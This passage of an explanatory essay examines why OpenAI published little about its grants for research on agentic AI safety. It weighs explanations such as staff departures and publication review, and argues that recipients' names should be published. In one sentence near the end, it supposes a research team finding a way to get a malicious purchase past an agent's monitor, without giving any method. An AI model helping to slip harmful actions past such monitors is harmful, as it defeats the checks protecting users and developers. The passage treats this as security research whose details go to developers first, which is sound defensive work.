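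OpenAI also helps pay for the AI Safety Fund, which names its grantees. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several philanthropists have contributed too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that now manages the fund, announced 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total. It did not say how much each received, but it gave the title of each project, so outsiders can trace the work.

### Why the reporting was thin

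OpenAI doesn't appear to have explained why it published so little about the agent grants. Several explanations are plausible, and each accounts for some of the missing information better than the rest.

The grants were small and administration is expensive, which could explain why OpenAI never assessed the results, since someone would have had to read and compare them all. It doesn't explain the missing list of winners well. If an employee spent an hour describing each project, 30 projects would take less than a working week. OpenAI published such descriptions for the policy grants, which averaged $71,000, well within the agentic AI call's range.

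**OpenAI relied on academics to publish.** The Duke researchers published papers and named their funder without visible prompting from OpenAI, which supports this explanation. The company's rules for the teen grants also leave publication to the researchers. But this approach works only if recipients publish and name their funder. No paper naming the agent grants has turned up, and OpenAI had also invited independent researchers, who may have less reason than professors to write for journals.

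**The grants came from a company with no legal duty to disclose them.** The agent grants are missing from the nonprofit's 2024 tax return, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company behind the mental health grants, also pays for the teen grants. By contrast, OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports $40.5 million in grants to 208 community organisations in December 2025. The Foundation, which is the renamed nonprofit, must also list such grants in its tax return. The company that paid for the agent grants could still have published a list of them.

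**The staff who wrote the white paper left.** At least four of its 16 authors left in 2024:

- Cullen O'Keefe appears to have resigned in April, according to Gizmodo's *Cullen O’Keefe*.
- Miles Brundage, one of the three lead authors, announced his departure in October, as Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported.
- Steven Adler, whose work had included the safety and control of agents, left in mid-November, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Researcher Resigns Citing Fear Of AI's Rapid Development* (2025).
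- Rosie Campbell, who had led the grants programme, left late in the year.

Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that OpenAI was splitting up his AGI Readiness team, which worked to prepare the company and the world for much more capable AI. He was handing some of its projects to a new Mission Alignment team. OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team in February 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left*. It is unclear whether anyone took over the agent grants.

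The timing of these departures fits the lack of a final account. An eight-month project that started on 9 February 2024 would have ended in early October. OpenAI published its lessons from the democratic inputs grants about three months after the teams' deadline, so a similar account of the agent grants would have been due around January 2025, and all four had left by then.

But the departures can't explain why OpenAI didn't name the winners in the spring of 2024, when Campbell, Brundage and Adler were still there. And not everyone who knew about the programme left. Shavit, the lead author who had publicly mentioned the grants, moved to OpenAI's national security policy team, according to *Yonadav Shavit (Yo)*, a profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

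Brundage's account suggests that publication review may have been another obstacle. He thought it reasonable for a company to review what its staff publish, but said the constraints had become too much for him. He was writing about his own research and didn't mention the grants, but if every public document needed approval, a report on other people's research may have been easy to put off.

OpenAI may also publish more about its grants when naming the recipients helps it make a public case. It gave details of the policy grants to the news outlet Semafor before announcing them, and its head of global affairs praised the recipients as laboratories of democracy (Chalfant, 2026, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*). A list of small technical projects on agents would have attracted less attention. This explanation is a guess based on the pattern of disclosures, and nobody at OpenAI has confirmed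 it.

For the Duke award, reliance on the researchers is the only one of these explanations with much support. The award wasn't small, the nonprofit made at least two of its payments, and none of the staff who left is known to have managed it.

### Whether small grants need reporting

Reporting takes time away from research. OpenAI's graduate fellowship provides $12,500 a month, or about $2,900 a week. At that rate, a report that took a researcher a week to write would use 29% of a $10,000 grant but 3% of a $100,000 one.

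Small grants also let researchers try risky ideas, many of which will fail. Researchers may be less willing to try them if the funder publishes a verdict on every project. Some results could also be dangerous to publish in full. For example, a team that found a reliable way to get a malicious purchase past an agent's monitor might reasonably tell developers first.

These are good reasons to keep reports short, let researchers delay sensitive details and skip formal evaluations of the smallest projects. They don't justify withholding recipients' names, because publishing names takes no time from research and seldom reveals anything dangerous.

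There are also strong reasons to publish more than names. OpenAI sells agents and was paying outsiders to study their risks. Brundage wrote that people are right to question policy ideas from industry because of its financial interests. The same doubt applies to a professor who takes OpenAI's money and then advises a government on agents, but the government can't take that into account unless it knows about the grant.

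Unpublished failures can also make the published successes misleading. Suppose 20 teams each test a different warning screen for purchases by agents, and none of the screens works. If each team uses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, there is a 64% chance that at least one will find an apparent benefit by luck. If only that team publishes, its screen will look effective. With a list of all 20 projects, readers would know to look for the other 19 results.

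Secrecy would also defeat the purpose of this programme, which was to support practices that Shavit wanted everyone to agree on. If only OpenAI staff have read the research, a travel firm can't adopt a better approval screen, and a court can't expect it to.
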